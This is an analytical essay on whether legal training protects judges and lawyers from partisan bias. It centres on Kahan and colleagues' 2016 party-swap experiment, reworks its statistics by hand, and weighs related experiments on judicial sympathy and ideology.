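Law therefore only partly meets the conditions for reliable intuition. But resisting group loyalty may require less than accuracy does. A judge with a poor sense of what matters in a lease might attend to the wrong clause, but her mistakes would not systematically favour her own side. For training to protect her, it only has to direct her attention to something other than the litigants' identities.

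### Experts who do not notice the border

Domain-specific immunity implies that experts are about as biased as everyone else outside their field. Mars (2026), in *Transitive Expert Error and Routing Problems in Complex AI Systems*, argues that they can reason worse than novices when an unfamiliar problem resembles the ones they know. The expert recognises a pattern that isn't there, and the recognition feels just as it does in her own field, so nothing prompts her to check. If she does stop to think, she applies her own field's concepts and produces a more elaborate defence of the same mistake. A novice who finds the problem strange is more likely to be cautious.

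Mars expects this to happen most when two fields share a vocabulary, when other people want an immediate answer, and when feedback comes late. All three can apply to a judge who has to assess scientific evidence. Courts and laboratories both use words such as "cause" and "proof" but apply different standards to them, and a judge may not notice that she has moved from one field into the other.

Mars's paper is theoretical, and the evidence it cites does not isolate the effect of experts leaving their own domain. It cites Philip Tetlock's 20-year study of political and economic forecasts, in which experts did only slightly better than chance. But politics may be too unpredictable for anyone to forecast well, in which case the poor results would reflect the environment rather than experts working outside their domain. The paper also cites research in which surgeons and internists recommended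 different treatments for identical cases, but those doctors were still practising medicine.

The error Mars describes also differs from identity-protective cognition, since an expert can misapply a familiar pattern without favouring any group. The two could still combine. A judge reading a gun control study might be as partisan about it as her neighbours, but more confident that she had been fair, because weighing evidence is her profession.

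## The 2016 experiment on judges, lawyers, students and the public

In a post for the Cultural Cognition Project, Kahan described the experiment as a follow-up to *They Saw a Protest*, meant to test whether judges would show the same bias as that study's mock jurors. He and his colleagues wrote two legal problems, each a party-swap experiment about the meaning of a statute. Every participant received both problems and then rated the seriousness of eight risks, including global warming and marijuana legalisation.

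### The participants

According to their abstract, Kahan and colleagues recruited 800 members of the American public, 253 judges, 217 lawyers and 284 law students. The methods section lists 225 lawyers and 250 students, but only the abstract's figures add up to the article's total of 1,554 participants.

The polling firm YouGov selected a nationally representative sample of the public. The judges served on state courts, about half at trial level and half at appellate level. About 200 had responded to invitations at judicial conferences, and the others had attended online lectures. The lawyers came from six states and Washington, DC, and the students from the law schools at Harvard, Yale, Temple and William & Mary. Kahan and colleagues excluded students who had not completed a semester. They described the study to participants only as concerning legal and related forms of reasoning.

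The researchers cut the standard short questionnaire on cultural worldviews from twelve items to four because they thought judges might abandon a survey with too many questions about their values. Two items concerned individual freedom (for example, whether the government should stop telling people how to live), and two concerned equality (for example, whether a more even distribution of wealth would improve society). The researchers put these items last because answering them first might have brought people's group loyalties to mind before they decided the cases.

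The public was the most hierarchical and individualistic in outlook of the four groups, while judges and lawyers leaned communitarian. But these differences were small compared with the variation across the whole sample.

### Water containers in a wildlife reserve

In the first problem, called Littering, participants took the role of a trial judge. A fictional federal law forbids "littering, disposing, or depositing any form of garbage, refuse, junk, or other debris" in a national wildlife reserve. The defendants left 400 reusable ten-gallon containers of drinking water unattended in a desert reserve on the Mexican border. They face a possible fine of $500 per container, or $200,000 in total.

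The defendants ask the judge to dismiss the case. They argue that they have not thrown anything away, because they put the containers there temporarily and expect people to use and reuse them. The government replies that leaving a container unattended counts as "depositing" it, and that "junk" and "debris" cover any manmade object foreign to the habitat.

Half the participants read that the defendants belonged to a group that helps immigrants and had placed the water along a desert route where undocumented farm workers risk dying of dehydration. The other half read that the defendants were construction workers who were building a fence to keep illegal immigrants out and planned to drink the water themselves during three months of work.

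Kahan and colleagues expected this swap to divide hierarchical individualists from egalitarian communitarians, who tend to disagree about how serious a threat illegal immigration is. A ruling against the aid workers would affirm the hierarchical individualists' outlook and threaten the egalitarian communitarians', while a ruling against the fence builders would do the reverse. The researchers, one of whom was a trial judge in Ohio, considered the defendants' identity irrelevant to what the statute meant.

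The wording of the fictional law closely follows a real federal regulation, under which courts had recently decided a similar case. Daniel Millis, an activist with the group No More Deaths, left gallon bottles of water for migrants in an Arizona wildlife refuge. As the Ninth Circuit recounted in *USA v. Daniel Milli* (2010), a magistrate judge found him guilty and a district court upheld the conviction. The Ninth Circuit overturned it by two votes to one, ruling that the water did not meet the definition of waste, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Border activist's littering conviction is overturned* (2010). These judges disagreed on nearly the same question the experiment posed, which suggests that the ambiguity is real but does not show whether politics influenced their answers.

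### A police officer's leak

The second problem, Disclosure, concerned a criminal appeal. A fictional state law makes it a felony for a government employee to "knowingly" violate a ban on disclosing confidential information about a private citizen. A police officer told his sister, who runs a family-planning centre, that a job applicant belongs to a group opposed to the centre's work. He took the information from a police file. He admits knowing that the leak broke department policy, but says he did not know the law existed.

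The appeal depends on what "knowingly" covers. On one reading, the prosecution must prove only that the officer knew he was disclosing confidential information about a private citizen. On the other, it must also prove that he knew he was breaking the law. American precedent offers some support for each reading. In 1971 the Supreme Court held that a company could "knowingly" violate a shipping regulation without knowing that the regulation existed. In 1985 it held that a man accused of misusing food stamps could be convicted only if he knew that what he did was unauthorised.

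In one version, the sister's centre provides information on birth control and abortion, and the applicant belongs to an anti-abortion group. In the other, the centre is religious and counsels women on alternatives to abortion, and the applicant belongs to an abortion-rights group. The officer's act and excuse are the same in both versions.

Here the researchers expected hierarchical communitarians to disagree with egalitarian individualists, as they had over the abortion protest. They predicted that hierarchical communitarians would want to excuse an officer who protected a pro-life centre and convict one who protected a pro-choice centre, and that egalitarian individualists would want the opposite.

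### How the four groups ruled

Participants read one version of each problem and chose between the two interpretations. Members of the public split almost evenly over Disclosure. In Littering, they split almost evenly over the fence builders, but 65% found that the aid workers had broken the law.

In both versions of each problem, clear majorities of judges and lawyers reached the same result: the officer had broken the law, and the people who left the water had not. Students agreed about the officer, but in Littering they were almost evenly divided over the aid workers and favoured the fence builders by 62% to 38%.

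This lends some support to Llewellyn's view that trained lawyers agree even when the words of a rule leave the answer open. The texts of the two statutes did not compel either result, and members of the public showed little agreement. But a majority can agree while the dissenters divide along group lines, so the researchers also compared people with the same outlook across the two versions.

### Calculating the identity impact by hand

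The identity impact is how many percentage points more likely a person is to reach a result when it affirms their group than when it threatens their group. In Littering, it can be estimated by averaging two differences. For hierarchical individualists, the difference is the share who ruled against the aid workers minus the share who ruled against the fence builders. For egalitarian communitarians, the subtraction is reversed.

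Among the public, 77% of hierarchical individualists found a violation by the aid workers, and 41% found one by the fence builders. For egalitarian communitarians, the figures were 52% and 74%. The calculation is:

((77 − 41) + (74 − 52)) ÷ 2 = (36 + 22) ÷ 2 = 29 points

The table applies the same method to the public, the students and the lawyers. A positive shift means that people favoured their own side.

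| Littering | Violation by aid workers | Violation by fence builders | Shift toward own side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public, hierarchical individualist | 77% | 41% | +36 |
| Public, egalitarian communitarian | 52% | 74% | +22 |
| Students, hierarchical individualist | 63% | 36% | +27 |
| Students, egalitarian communitarian | 43% | 32% | −11 |
| Lawyers, hierarchical individualist | 40% | 33% | +7 |
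| Lawyers, egalitarian communitarian | 33% | 25% | −8 |

The average is 29 points for the public, 8 for the students and about zero for the lawyers. (One sentence in the article has the egalitarian communitarian lawyers leaning the other way, but it contradicts the percentages given beside it.)

Lawyers of both outlooks were harder on the aid workers, hierarchical individualists by 7 points and egalitarian communitarians by 8, although the egalitarian communitarians' outlook should have inclined them to be lenient. Because this small difference was about the same on both sides, loyalty to opposing groups did not cause it. A researcher who looked only at the hierarchical individualists might have suspected bias, so the calculation needs both outlooks.

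Both student groups were harder on the aid workers, one by 27 points and the other by 11. The average was 19 points, with worldview adding 8 in one group and subtracting 8 in the other. The students therefore reacted strongly to the change of defendants, but most of their reaction did not depend on their worldview.

In Disclosure, egalitarian individualists favour their own side by being harder on the officer who helped the pro-life centre, and hierarchical communitarians do so by being harder on the one who helped the pro-choice centre.

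| Disclosure | Violation, pro-choice centre | Violation, pro-life centre | Shift toward own side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public, egalitarian individualist | 52% | 60% | +8 |
| Public, hierarchical communitarian | 53% | 39% | +14 |
| Students, egalitarian individualist | 65% | 86% | +21 |
| Students, hierarchical communitarian | 78% | 63% | +15 |
| Lawyers, egalitarian individualist | 88% | 95% | +7 |
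| Lawyers, hierarchical communitarian | 83% | 82% | +1 |

These shifts average 11 points for the public, 18 for the students and 4 for the lawyers. On this problem the students look more biased than the public, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that legal training had already begun to protect them. However, the student percentages are imprecise, since each would be based on about 35 people if the 284 students were spread evenly over four outlooks and two versions.

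Kahan and colleagues report the judges' rulings by outlook in charts and prose. In Littering, judges of both outlooks were slightly less likely to find a violation by the fence builders than by the aid workers. Hierarchical individualist judges were a little harder on both sets of defendants than egalitarian communitarian judges were. Neither difference fits identity-protective cognition, which would have shifted the two groups of judges in opposite directions.

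### The modelled estimates

The researchers then estimated the identity impact with a regression model. The model used each person's actual scores on the worldview scales, whereas simple percentages group together everyone on the same side of the average, however strongly they hold their outlook. The researchers used the model to estimate how someone one standard deviation from the average on both scales would rule in each version. They repeated the calculation a thousand times, varying it randomly to reflect the uncertainty in the model, to see how much the estimate might be off.

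The table gives the modelled identity impact in percentage points, with the 95% margin of error.

| Group | Littering | Disclosure | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 29 (±9) | 16 (±9) | 22 (±6) |
| Students | 8 (±20) | 15 (±18) | 12 (±14) |
| Lawyers | −1 (±22) | 5 (±19) | 2 (±14) |
| Judges | −6 (±20) | −5 (±14) | −5 (±12) |

The model's results for Littering agree with the hand calculation. For Disclosure, the model gives a larger impact for the public, 16 points instead of 11. The two methods need not match exactly, because the model describes a person with a fairly pronounced outlook, while the percentages include people who are barely on one side of the average.

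An average of 22 points is a large bias. If 100 members of the public with these outlooks judged such a case, about 22 more would find a violation when that result suited their group than when it didn't. The judges' figure of −5 would mean they leaned slightly against their own side, but the margin of error easily includes zero.

The differences between groups are clearer than the estimate for any one profession. The impact of worldview was 27 points (±14) larger among the public than among judges, and 20 points (±16) larger than among lawyers. Neither range includes zero, so these differences are unlikely to be due to chance.

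The students' estimated bias was 12 points, but the estimate is too uncertain to rule out either zero bias or a bias as large as the public's 22 points.

### How strongly the data favour "no effect"

A conventional significance test calculates how often chance would produce a result at least as large as the one observed if there were no effect. If that would happen less than 5% of the time, researchers usually reject the assumption of no effect. But failing to reject it is not evidence that the effect is zero, because a study that is too small can miss a real effect.

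After seeing the public's results, Kahan and colleagues calculated that 225 people in each professional group would give them a better than 95% chance of detecting an equally large effect, and a better than 80% chance of detecting an effect half that size. This makes it unlikely that they missed a bias of 11 points or more. They also calculated likelihood ratios to measure how strongly the data supported the claim that judges had no bias at all.

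Here the rival hypotheses are different sizes of the judges' true identity impact. If the true impact is zero, the results of repeated experiments would form a bell curve around zero. If it is 10 points, they would form the same curve around 10. The ratio is the height of one curve at the observed result divided by the height of the other.

For the judges, the observed result was −5 and the standard error, which sets the width of the curve, was about 6. The result is therefore 0.8 standard errors from zero and 2.5 from 10. The height of a bell curve *z* standard errors from its centre is proportional to e^(−z²/2), so the relative heights are about 0.71 and 0.044, a ratio of about 16. Kahan and colleagues report 20, and the difference is probably due to rounding.

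They made the same comparison for impacts of 5 and 22 points. The next table shows how many times more consistent the data were with no effect than with each alternative.

| Alternative hypothesis | Judges | Lawyers |
|---|---|---|
| Impact of 22 points, as large as the public's | Too large to be worth stating | More than 100 |
| Impact of 10 points | 20 | About 2 |
| Impact of 5 points | 2.7 | About 1 |

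The data are decisive against the hypothesis that judges are as biased as the public, and strong against a 10-point bias. They are weak against a 5-point bias. Someone who initially thought that no bias and a 5-point bias were equally likely should now put the odds at 2.7 to 1 in favour of no bias, or about 73%. A sceptic who began by thinking a 5-point bias three times as likely as none should end up close to even odds:

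1/3 × 2.7 = 0.9

A bias of that size would matter to litigants. If 100 judges of opposing outlooks heard a close case like these, about five would rule differently depending on whose side stood to benefit.

The evidence on lawyers is weaker. It rules out a bias as large as the public's, but it only slightly favours no bias over a 10-point bias and cannot distinguish no bias from a 5-point bias.

For students, a 10-point impact fit the data best of the four values, a little more than twice as well as a 22-point impact and nearly twice as well as a 5-point one. Kahan and colleagues conclude that students were probably about half as biased as the public. That is the best single estimate, but ratios of about two are too small to rule out a 22-point or 5-point impact.

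The researchers also compared judges with lawyers because, under the hypothesis of acquired neutrality, only judges should resist the bias. The gap between the two professions was 8 points, with a margin of error of 19 points. The data fit a true gap of 10 points only 1.2 times as well as no gap. The experiment therefore provides almost no evidence that the habit of judging protects people more than a lawyer's training and practice do, but it could easily have missed a moderate difference.

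### The same people on climate change and marijuana

After the legal problems, participants rated the risk that eight things pose to human health, safety or prosperity, from 0 (no risk) to 7 (very high risk). The researchers combined these ratings into two scales. The environmental scale covered global warming, nuclear power, air pollution and water pollution. The social deviance scale covered marijuana legalisation, teenage pregnancy, domestic terrorism and drug trafficking.

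Earlier research had found that hierarchical individualists worry less about environmental risks than egalitarian communitarians do, and that hierarchical communitarians worry more about social deviance than egalitarian individualists do. If judges and lawyers had general immunity to identity-protective cognition, these gaps should have been much smaller among them than among the public.

Kahan and colleagues found clear gaps in all four groups. Their regression coefficients allow a rough comparison of the sizes. For a member of the public, each standard deviation toward hierarchy lowered concern about the environment by 0.45 standard deviations, and each standard deviation toward individualism lowered it by another 0.25. A hierarchical individualist who is one standard deviation from the average on both scales is therefore 0.70 below the middle, and the corresponding egalitarian communitarian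 is 0.70 above it, so the gap between them is 1.40. The same arithmetic for the other groups gives these results:

| Group | Gap on environmental risks | Gap on social deviance risks |
|---|---|---|
| Public | 1.40 | 0.26 |
| Students | 1.12 | 0.38 |
| Lawyers | 0.66 | 0.30 |
| Judges | 1.12 | 0.40 |

Judges' views on the environment depended on their worldviews about four-fifths as much as the public's did, and their views on social deviance depended on their worldviews somewhat more. This is the experiment's best evidence that whatever made judges agree about the statutes did not extend to other subjects. It also counts against the idea that the judges in the sample simply lacked strong cultural commitments.

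The lawyers' results were mixed. On environmental risks, the gap between lawyers with different outlooks was less than half the public's, which might suggest some resistance outside legal questions. But lawyers showed no resistance on social deviance, and judges, who have the same legal training, showed little on the environment. Kahan and colleagues acknowledge that the gaps varied in size, but say the pattern does not suggest that either legal practice or experience as a judge protects people from identity-protective cognition on questions outside the law.

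These questions had no party swap, so they show a correlation between outlook and perceived risk rather than a change in how people weighed the same evidence. The researchers interpret the correlation as identity-protective cognition because they had seen it in earlier studies of the same risks.

### What the researchers concluded

Kahan and colleagues concluded that the results best supported domain-specific immunity. Judges and lawyers did not share the public's bias on the legal problems, which counts against universal vulnerability, but they were divided over risk, which counts against general immunity.

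"'Ideology' or 'Situation Sense'?" attributes the contrary findings in studies of real rulings to how those studies select cases and label outcomes. The experiment avoided both problems because every judge decided the same cases, and the details that differed between versions were legally irrelevant.

The students' results partly agreed with those of Redding and Reppucci, who also found students more prone to bias than judges on a question of ordinary legal reasoning. Kahan and his co-authors still consider the students' apparent partial resistance important. Law students probably have above-average analytic skill, which on Kahan's account should make them more biased than the public, so any reduction in bias would suggest that professional judgment begins to develop in law school.

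Judges are hard to recruit, and their results were similar to those of lawyers, so the researchers suggested that future experiments on legal reasoning could use lawyers instead.

Kahan and colleagues thought the findings reflected well on judges but were bad news for public trust. Even if judges of different outlooks agree on a case that divides the public, people on the losing side may still regard the ruling as partisan, because they lack the training to recognise the legal reasons for it. The researchers call this the law's "neutrality communication problem". Judges' written opinions are supposed to assure the public that their decisions are impartial, but the researchers argue that the legal profession knows little about how to write opinions that achieve this. They recommend studying the problem with experiments, as others have done for science communication.

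Finally, they considered whether the findings might apply to climate scientists. Some commentators, including some scientists, had claimed that identity-protective cognition distorts climate research and makes reports by bodies such as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change unreliable. If true, this would weaken the main reason for relying on a scientific consensus, which is that scientists are willing to revise it when new evidence contradicts it.

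Kahan and colleagues give two replies. The firmer one is that experiments on the public are not evidence of bias among scientists working in their own field, just as they were a poor guide to how judges decide cases. The other is that their experiment gives some positive reason to doubt that scientists have this bias. They used Margolis's account of how experts assess risk to correctly predict how judges would behave. They therefore think it reasonable to expect that climate scientists, who have their own trained prototypes, would also resist the bias when assessing evidence about the climate.

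This second reply depends on the strength of the analogy between the two professions, and it assumes that trained pattern recognition protected the judges. The researchers present it cautiously, writing that "discount does not mean dismiss". They say that stronger evidence could change their view, and that the strongest would come from experiments on the scientists themselves.

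## What the 2016 results establish and where they are weak

The firmest result of the 2016 experiment is that worldview affected the public's rulings much more than the judges'. Even at the low end of the margin of error, the difference was 13 points, so it is no longer reasonable to assume that judges read statutes with as much bias as the public.

Kahan and colleagues go further and conclude that judges and lawyers largely resist the bias in legal work, that they lack this resistance elsewhere, and that it comes from professional judgment. Each conclusion needs extra assumptions, and most of the reasons to doubt them are visible in the researchers' published figures and materials.

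### How small a bias the experiment could detect

The researchers planned for about 225 people in each professional group, which they expected to give them a better than 80% chance of detecting a bias of about 11 points, half the size of the public's. The standard errors they obtained imply that the chance was less than 50%.

An estimate counts as statistically significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. The judges' standard error was 6 points, so their estimate had to reach about 11.8 points. If judges truly had an 11-point bias, estimates from repeated experiments would scatter around 11, and about 45% would reach 11.8. This chance of detecting the bias is called statistical power. The next table gives the same calculation for other sizes of bias, and for lawyers, whose standard error was 7 points.

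| True bias | Chance of detecting it in judges | Chance of detecting it in lawyers |
|---|---|---|
| 22 points | 96% | 88% |
| 11 points | 45% | 35% |
| 5 points | 13% | 11% |

The public's results already indicated this problem. Their standard error was 3 points with 800 people. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, so a group of 225 should have one of about 5.7 points, close to the judges' actual standard error. Kahan and colleagues state their planning figure without showing the calculation and may have based it on a different measure of the effect.

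Despite the low power, the judges' result is informative because it limits the sizes of bias compatible with the data. The judges' range runs from −17 to 7 points, which excludes a bias of 11 points. But chance probably strengthened the result. The ratio of 20 to 1 against a 10-point bias is so high partly because the judges' estimate fell below zero, and the theory of situation sense gives no reason to expect judges to lean against their own side. If the estimate had been exactly zero, the ratio would have been about 4 to 1, which is also the typical ratio to expect from repeating the experiment on judges who have no bias.

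The lawyers' range is −12 to 16 points, which includes a bias nearly three-quarters as large as the public's. These numbers give little support to the claim that lawyers resist the bias completely, although lawyers probably have less of it than the public.

The researchers would have needed about 590 judges for an 80% chance of detecting an 11-point bias, and nearly 2,900 for a 5-point bias. In *Judicial Politics and Decisionmaking*, Rachlinski and Wistrich came closer to that scale, with 25 experiments on more than 2,200 judges. They used other cases and found that ideology had either no overall effect or a small one.

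### When nearly everyone gives the same answer

In Disclosure, the problem about the police officer's leak, between 82% and 95% of lawyers found a violation, depending on the group. With agreement this high, few lawyers are undecided enough for loyalty to change their answer, so even a strong influence can produce only a small shift in percentage points.

Loyalty can have the same effect on the odds in two groups but produce a smaller percentage-point difference in the group that already leans strongly one way. Suppose the odds that a person will find a violation are 1.9 times as high when that result suits their loyalties as when it doesn't. In a group that would otherwise split evenly, 58% will find a violation when that result suits them and 42% when it doesn't, a difference of 16 points. In a group where 87% would otherwise find a violation, the figures are 90% and 83%, a difference of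 7 points.

These two groups resemble the public and the lawyers in Disclosure. The model's estimate of identity's impact was 16 points for the public and 5 for the lawyers. Lawyers exactly as susceptible as the public would have shown an impact of about 7 points, so the estimate of 5 is poor evidence of resistance.

The table makes the same comparison for every group, using the regression coefficients that Kahan and colleagues published. Each value is the odds of finding a violation when that result suits a person's group, divided by the odds when it doesn't. A value of 1 means that loyalty has no influence.

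| Group | Littering | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Public | 3.4 | 1.9 |
| Students | 1.4 | 2.3 |
| Lawyers | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Judges | 0.7 | 0.7 |

The lawyers' value for Disclosure is very uncertain, since neither coefficient comparing lawyers with the public on that problem is close to statistical significance. The evidence for lawyers' resistance therefore comes almost entirely from Littering, the problem about water containers. Between 25% and 40% of each group of lawyers found a violation there, which left more room for loyalty to affect their answers, but no such effect appeared. The judges' values are below 1 on both problems, so their near-unanimity does not seem to be hiding a bias.

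Widespread agreement also makes it unclear whether lawyers had any temptation to resist. Kahan and colleagues describe the issue in Disclosure, a mistake about the law, as familiar. Lawyers learn early that ignorance of the law is usually no excuse. A lawyer who remembers this may reach an answer before thinking about abortion, while a layperson has no such rule to apply. If so, the experiment measured knowledge of criminal law rather than impartiality.

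Kahan and colleagues maintain that both statutes were ambiguous, and the precedents on "knowingly" do point both ways. They could also reply that recognising a familiar type of case is what they mean by situation sense. The students' results partly support their position. Most students agreed with the lawyers that the officer had broken the law, which suggests that many knew the rule. Their answers still shifted by about 15 points with their worldview, so knowing the rule was apparently not enough to protect them from its influence.

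The two explanations predict different results for a case without a familiar answer. If only knowing the answer protects lawyers, their rulings should follow their worldviews when they don't know it. If situation sense protects them, they may disagree about such a case, but their disagreements should be unrelated to worldview. Testing this would require a party-swap experiment on a statute that divides lawyers about evenly, and neither of the 2016 problems divided them that way.

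### Two different kinds of test

The idea of domain-specific immunity depends on a contrast between the legal problems, where judges seemed protected, and the questions about risk, where they did not. But Kahan and colleagues swapped the parties only in the legal problems. For the risk questions, they had just a correlation between people's answers and their worldviews.

Such a correlation can exist without bias, as it did for Daphne and Rita, Kahan's hypothetical readers of a climate study. A judge who worries little about global warming may have formed that view over decades from newspapers and friends that a judge with a different outlook never encountered. We can't tell from her answer how she would treat new evidence.

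The ratings may also reflect differences in values. Participants rated the danger of legalising marijuana to "human health, safety, or prosperity", and two people who accept the same facts about the drug could weigh these three goods differently. Kahan and colleagues make a similar point in defence of judges whose opinions on the death penalty match their politics, and by the same reasoning, a match between worldview and perceived risk does not prove bias.

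Kahan and colleagues say they chose these eight risks because earlier studies had shown that such risks trigger identity-protective cognition. They add that ratings of this kind correlate strongly with more specific factual beliefs, such as whether human activity is warming the planet. But the earlier studies were mostly of the public, and Kahan and colleagues object when others draw conclusions about judges from such studies. They could answer that judges think about nuclear power as other members of the public do, because they have no relevant training. That may well be true, but it is one of the things the experiment was supposed to test.

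The lawyers were also less divided than the public over environmental risks, which further complicates the contrast. Individualism made almost no difference to their answers, and each worldview scale had a significantly weaker influence than it did among the public. If these correlations are good evidence of bias, then the weaker ones among lawyers are evidence of some resistance to it on questions outside the law.

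The tasks also put people in different roles. Kahan and colleagues asked participants to imagine they were judges when deciding the cases, but asked for their own opinions about the risks. A judge may be impartial when ruling on any subject but partisan when giving her own opinion. This would produce the same results as domain-specific immunity, but would have different consequences for a court deciding a dispute about climate science, because the judge might be as impartial about the science as about the statute.

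A fairer comparison would use random assignment for both tasks. Researchers could give judges a table of numbers and vary whether it indicates that a gun-control law works or fails, as Kahan's numeracy experiment did with the public. They could ask some judges to assess the numbers as part of a case and others as private citizens.

### Two statutes, volunteer judges and nothing at stake

Both legal problems were about what a statute meant, and in both the defendants admitted what they had done. In *They Saw a Protest*, by contrast, people had disagreed about what happened in a film. Judges often have to decide such questions of fact, especially in trials without a jury. A judge's trained sense of what type of case she faces might help her choose between two readings of "knowingly" but not help her decide whether a protester blocked a doorway, a possibility the experiment did not test.

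The researchers also excluded disputes about which values the law should serve, so that any effect of worldview would be clear evidence of bias. Many of the cases that make people suspicious of judges involve such disputes. *Are judges simply 'politicians in robes'?* (Evans 2015), by one of Kahan's co-authors, discusses a case about health-care subsidies, then pending before the Supreme Court, in which the law professor Eric Posner expected the justices to split into liberals and conservatives. The 2016 results are weak evidence about cases like that one. The participants were state judges, and cases that reach the Supreme Court tend to be those on which well-trained lawyers have already failed to agree.

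The judges were also volunteers. Many were attending professional meetings, including a conference for chief judges of state appeal courts and a seminar on forensic evidence. Judges who attend such events and agree to join a study of legal reasoning may be more careful than their colleagues. They could also have noticed the references to abortion or a border fence and tried not to look partisan. That would have been difficult, however, because each judge saw only one version of a case. To give a consistent answer, she would have had to imagine how she would rule if the parties were different, as an impartial judge ought to do anyway.

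Shortening the worldview questionnaire made it less precise. Cronbach's alpha measures how consistently people answer the items in a scale, with a maximum of 1. It was 0.73 for the hierarchy scale and 0.64 for the individualism scale, which Kahan and colleagues consider acceptable. Random error in a scale makes the influence of worldview look smaller than it is, and judges who were guarded about their values might have added to the error. But the same four items predicted judges' views on environmental risks about four-fifths as strongly as they predicted the public's. If the scale was precise enough to show an effect of worldview on those views, it should have shown at least some effect in the legal problems, so imprecise measurement is an unlikely explanation for the main result.

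The absence of real consequences is harder to assess. A judge who rules for migrants or against an abortion clinic may lose friends, attract hostile press coverage or, if elected, lose her seat. Nobody in the experiment faced these risks, even though protecting one's standing is the motive behind identity-protective cognition. But the hypothetical cases still produced a large bias in the public, who had no more at stake.

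Real cases differ from the experiment in other ways too. Participants read that an actual judge would do more research and hear the parties' arguments. That could make her more careful, but it would also give her well-made arguments for whichever result she preferred. Kahan's work on analytic skill suggests that the second possibility is a serious one. A judge also has to publish reasons that other judges may review, which should discourage her from using the weakest of those arguments.

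### Training, selection or the role of judge

Even if the judges in the experiment were impartial, training may not be the reason. People are not randomly assigned to law school. Those who choose law may already enjoy applying rules, even to people they dislike, and those who become judges have gone through further selection. Lawyers also differ from the public in education and income. The typical member of the public sample had some college education but no degree, and the regression models did not adjust for education or reasoning skill.

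Kahan and colleagues would reply that education is an unlikely explanation because, in earlier studies, people with better reasoning skills were more biased. The best check would be to give the same statutes to equally educated people without legal training, such as engineers or doctors. If they resisted the bias as well as lawyers did, legal training could not be the reason.

The student results partly test whether selection explains the lawyers' resistance. The students had already chosen law and gained admission to law school, but had little or no experience of practice. If selection alone were responsible, they should have been as resistant as the lawyers. Their estimated bias was 12 points, compared with 2 for lawyers and −5 for judges, but the margins of error are too wide to establish that bias falls with training. Assuming the groups are independent, the difference between students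 and lawyers is 10 points, give or take about 20, and the difference between students and judges is 17 points, give or take about 18. Both ranges include zero. The students were also younger, so any real difference might reflect age or generation.

The judicial role itself is another possible cause. In his University of Minnesota doctoral dissertation, *The Psychology of Legal Decision Making*, Pryor (2016) tested whether asking people to think "like a judge" makes them less partisan. He illustrated the idea with Justice Clarence Thomas's dissent in *Lawrence v. Texas*. Thomas called a Texas ban on gay sex "uncommonly silly" and wrote that he would vote to repeal it if he were a legislator, but he concluded that it was constitutional.

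Pryor ran three experiments on laypeople and law students, asking some participants to decide a political controversy as a judge would. He gave the comparison group a neutral instruction in one experiment and asked it to think politically in the other two, where the choice was for or against oil and gas interests. In all three, the participants asked to decide as a judge would relied less on their own preferences than the comparison group did.

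He attributes this to motivation. People want to defend their opinions, but they also want to be accurate and fair. Imagining themselves as judges strengthens their wish to be fair. It also makes unwelcome arguments less painful to accept, because they can take pride in having been objective. On this account, a judge may be as interested in the litigants' politics as anyone else and still set them aside because she wants to get the law right. Situation sense would instead keep her attention on other features of the case.

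Role alone cannot explain the 2016 results, because Kahan and colleagues gave the public the same instruction to imagine being judges, and the public still showed an average bias of 22 points. If the instruction works as Pryor found, the public's bias might have been larger without it. However, Pryor also found strong evidence that even a little legal training makes people much more responsive to the instruction and better at recognising strong legal arguments. Training and role could therefore work together. Lawyers might have resisted the bias because they know how to follow the instruction. If so, they might resist it less when arguing for a client or talking politics at home.

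In a fourth experiment, Pryor showed some participants a negative image that was unrelated to the legal question. It influenced those who were thinking like judges as much as it influenced the others, which suggests that adopting a judge's role is not enough to keep irrelevant details from affecting a decision. In an observational study of Supreme Court arguments, he also found that laughter in the courtroom was associated with how the justices voted, after allowing for political and strategic factors. That association may not be causal, since a lawyer with a strong case may find it easier to joke. Neither finding concerns group loyalty.

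## Other experiments on judges, and their rulings, to 2026

The 2016 experiment tested whether judges favour litigants from their own side. Other experimenters have found that judges favour litigants they feel sorry for, but that liberal and conservative judges differ little in how they decide hypothetical cases. Scholars who count real rulings, however, find differences between Republican and Democratic appointees in nearly every kind of case, and very large ones in some recent political disputes.

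### Sympathy for litigants

*Heart Versus Head* (2015), by Andrew Wistrich, Jeffrey Rachlinski and Chris Guthrie, reports a series of experiments in which judges decided hypothetical cases. The researchers kept the legal question the same and varied how sympathetic the litigant was. In one case, a man had pasted a fake American visa into his genuine passport, and the judges had to decide whether a forgery law covered this. Some judges read that he had come to earn money for his daughter's medical treatment, while others read that a drug cartel had sent him to hunt someone down. Judges tended to rule for the more sympathetic litigant. Rachlinski and Wistrich also describe this tendency in their 2017 review of research on judges.

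Liberal and conservative judges shifted in the same direction, so a party-swap experiment would have found an identity impact of about zero, as one did for the lawyers in the 2016 experiment who were all slightly harder on the aid workers. Judges without partisan bias can still let their feelings about a litigant influence how they read a statute.

One objection is that some of the facts the researchers varied were legally relevant. When the wording of a criminal law is unclear, a judge may reasonably ask what harm the legislature wanted to prevent, and a hired killer with a false visa is closer to causing that harm than a desperate father with one. If so, part of the shift was ordinary legal reasoning.

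In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought* (2016), Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn tested judges under more realistic working conditions. They gave about thirty US federal judges 55 minutes to decide an appeal from an international criminal tribunal, with written briefs on a single point of law. They varied a weak precedent and some legally irrelevant characteristics of the defendant. The defendant's characteristics had a large effect on the judges' decisions, but the precedent had no detectable effect. The judges' written reasons discussed precedent and policy and did not mention those characteristics.

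This is a problem for the theory of situation sense, which holds that training directs a judge's attention away from such details. The experiment did not test loyalty to a judge's own group, and with so few judges and only one case, the size of the effect is uncertain. But the result suggests that training may not protect judges from irrelevant facts in general, even if it protects them from partisan bias. It also suggests that nobody can rule out such an influence by reading a judge's opinion.

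### Ideology in hypothetical cases

Rachlinski and Wistrich, working with Guthrie, directly tested the influence of ideology in their 25 experiments on bankruptcy, criminal law and civil disputes. Overall, a judge's ideology made either no difference or a difference of about a quarter of a standard deviation, which they describe as "very little".

To see what this means for rulings, suppose that judges' inclinations in a case follow a bell curve, with the average liberal and the average conservative a quarter of a standard deviation apart. Each judge rules for the plaintiff if her inclination is above some threshold. If the case splits judges evenly, about 55% of one group and 45% of the other will rule for the plaintiff. If 90% of all judges would rule for the plaintiff, the figures are about 92% and 88%.

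Ideology would rarely matter in an easy case, but in an evenly balanced one a litigant's chances would differ by about 10 percentage points depending on the judge. The effect could also be larger than the overall figure in a few of the cases.

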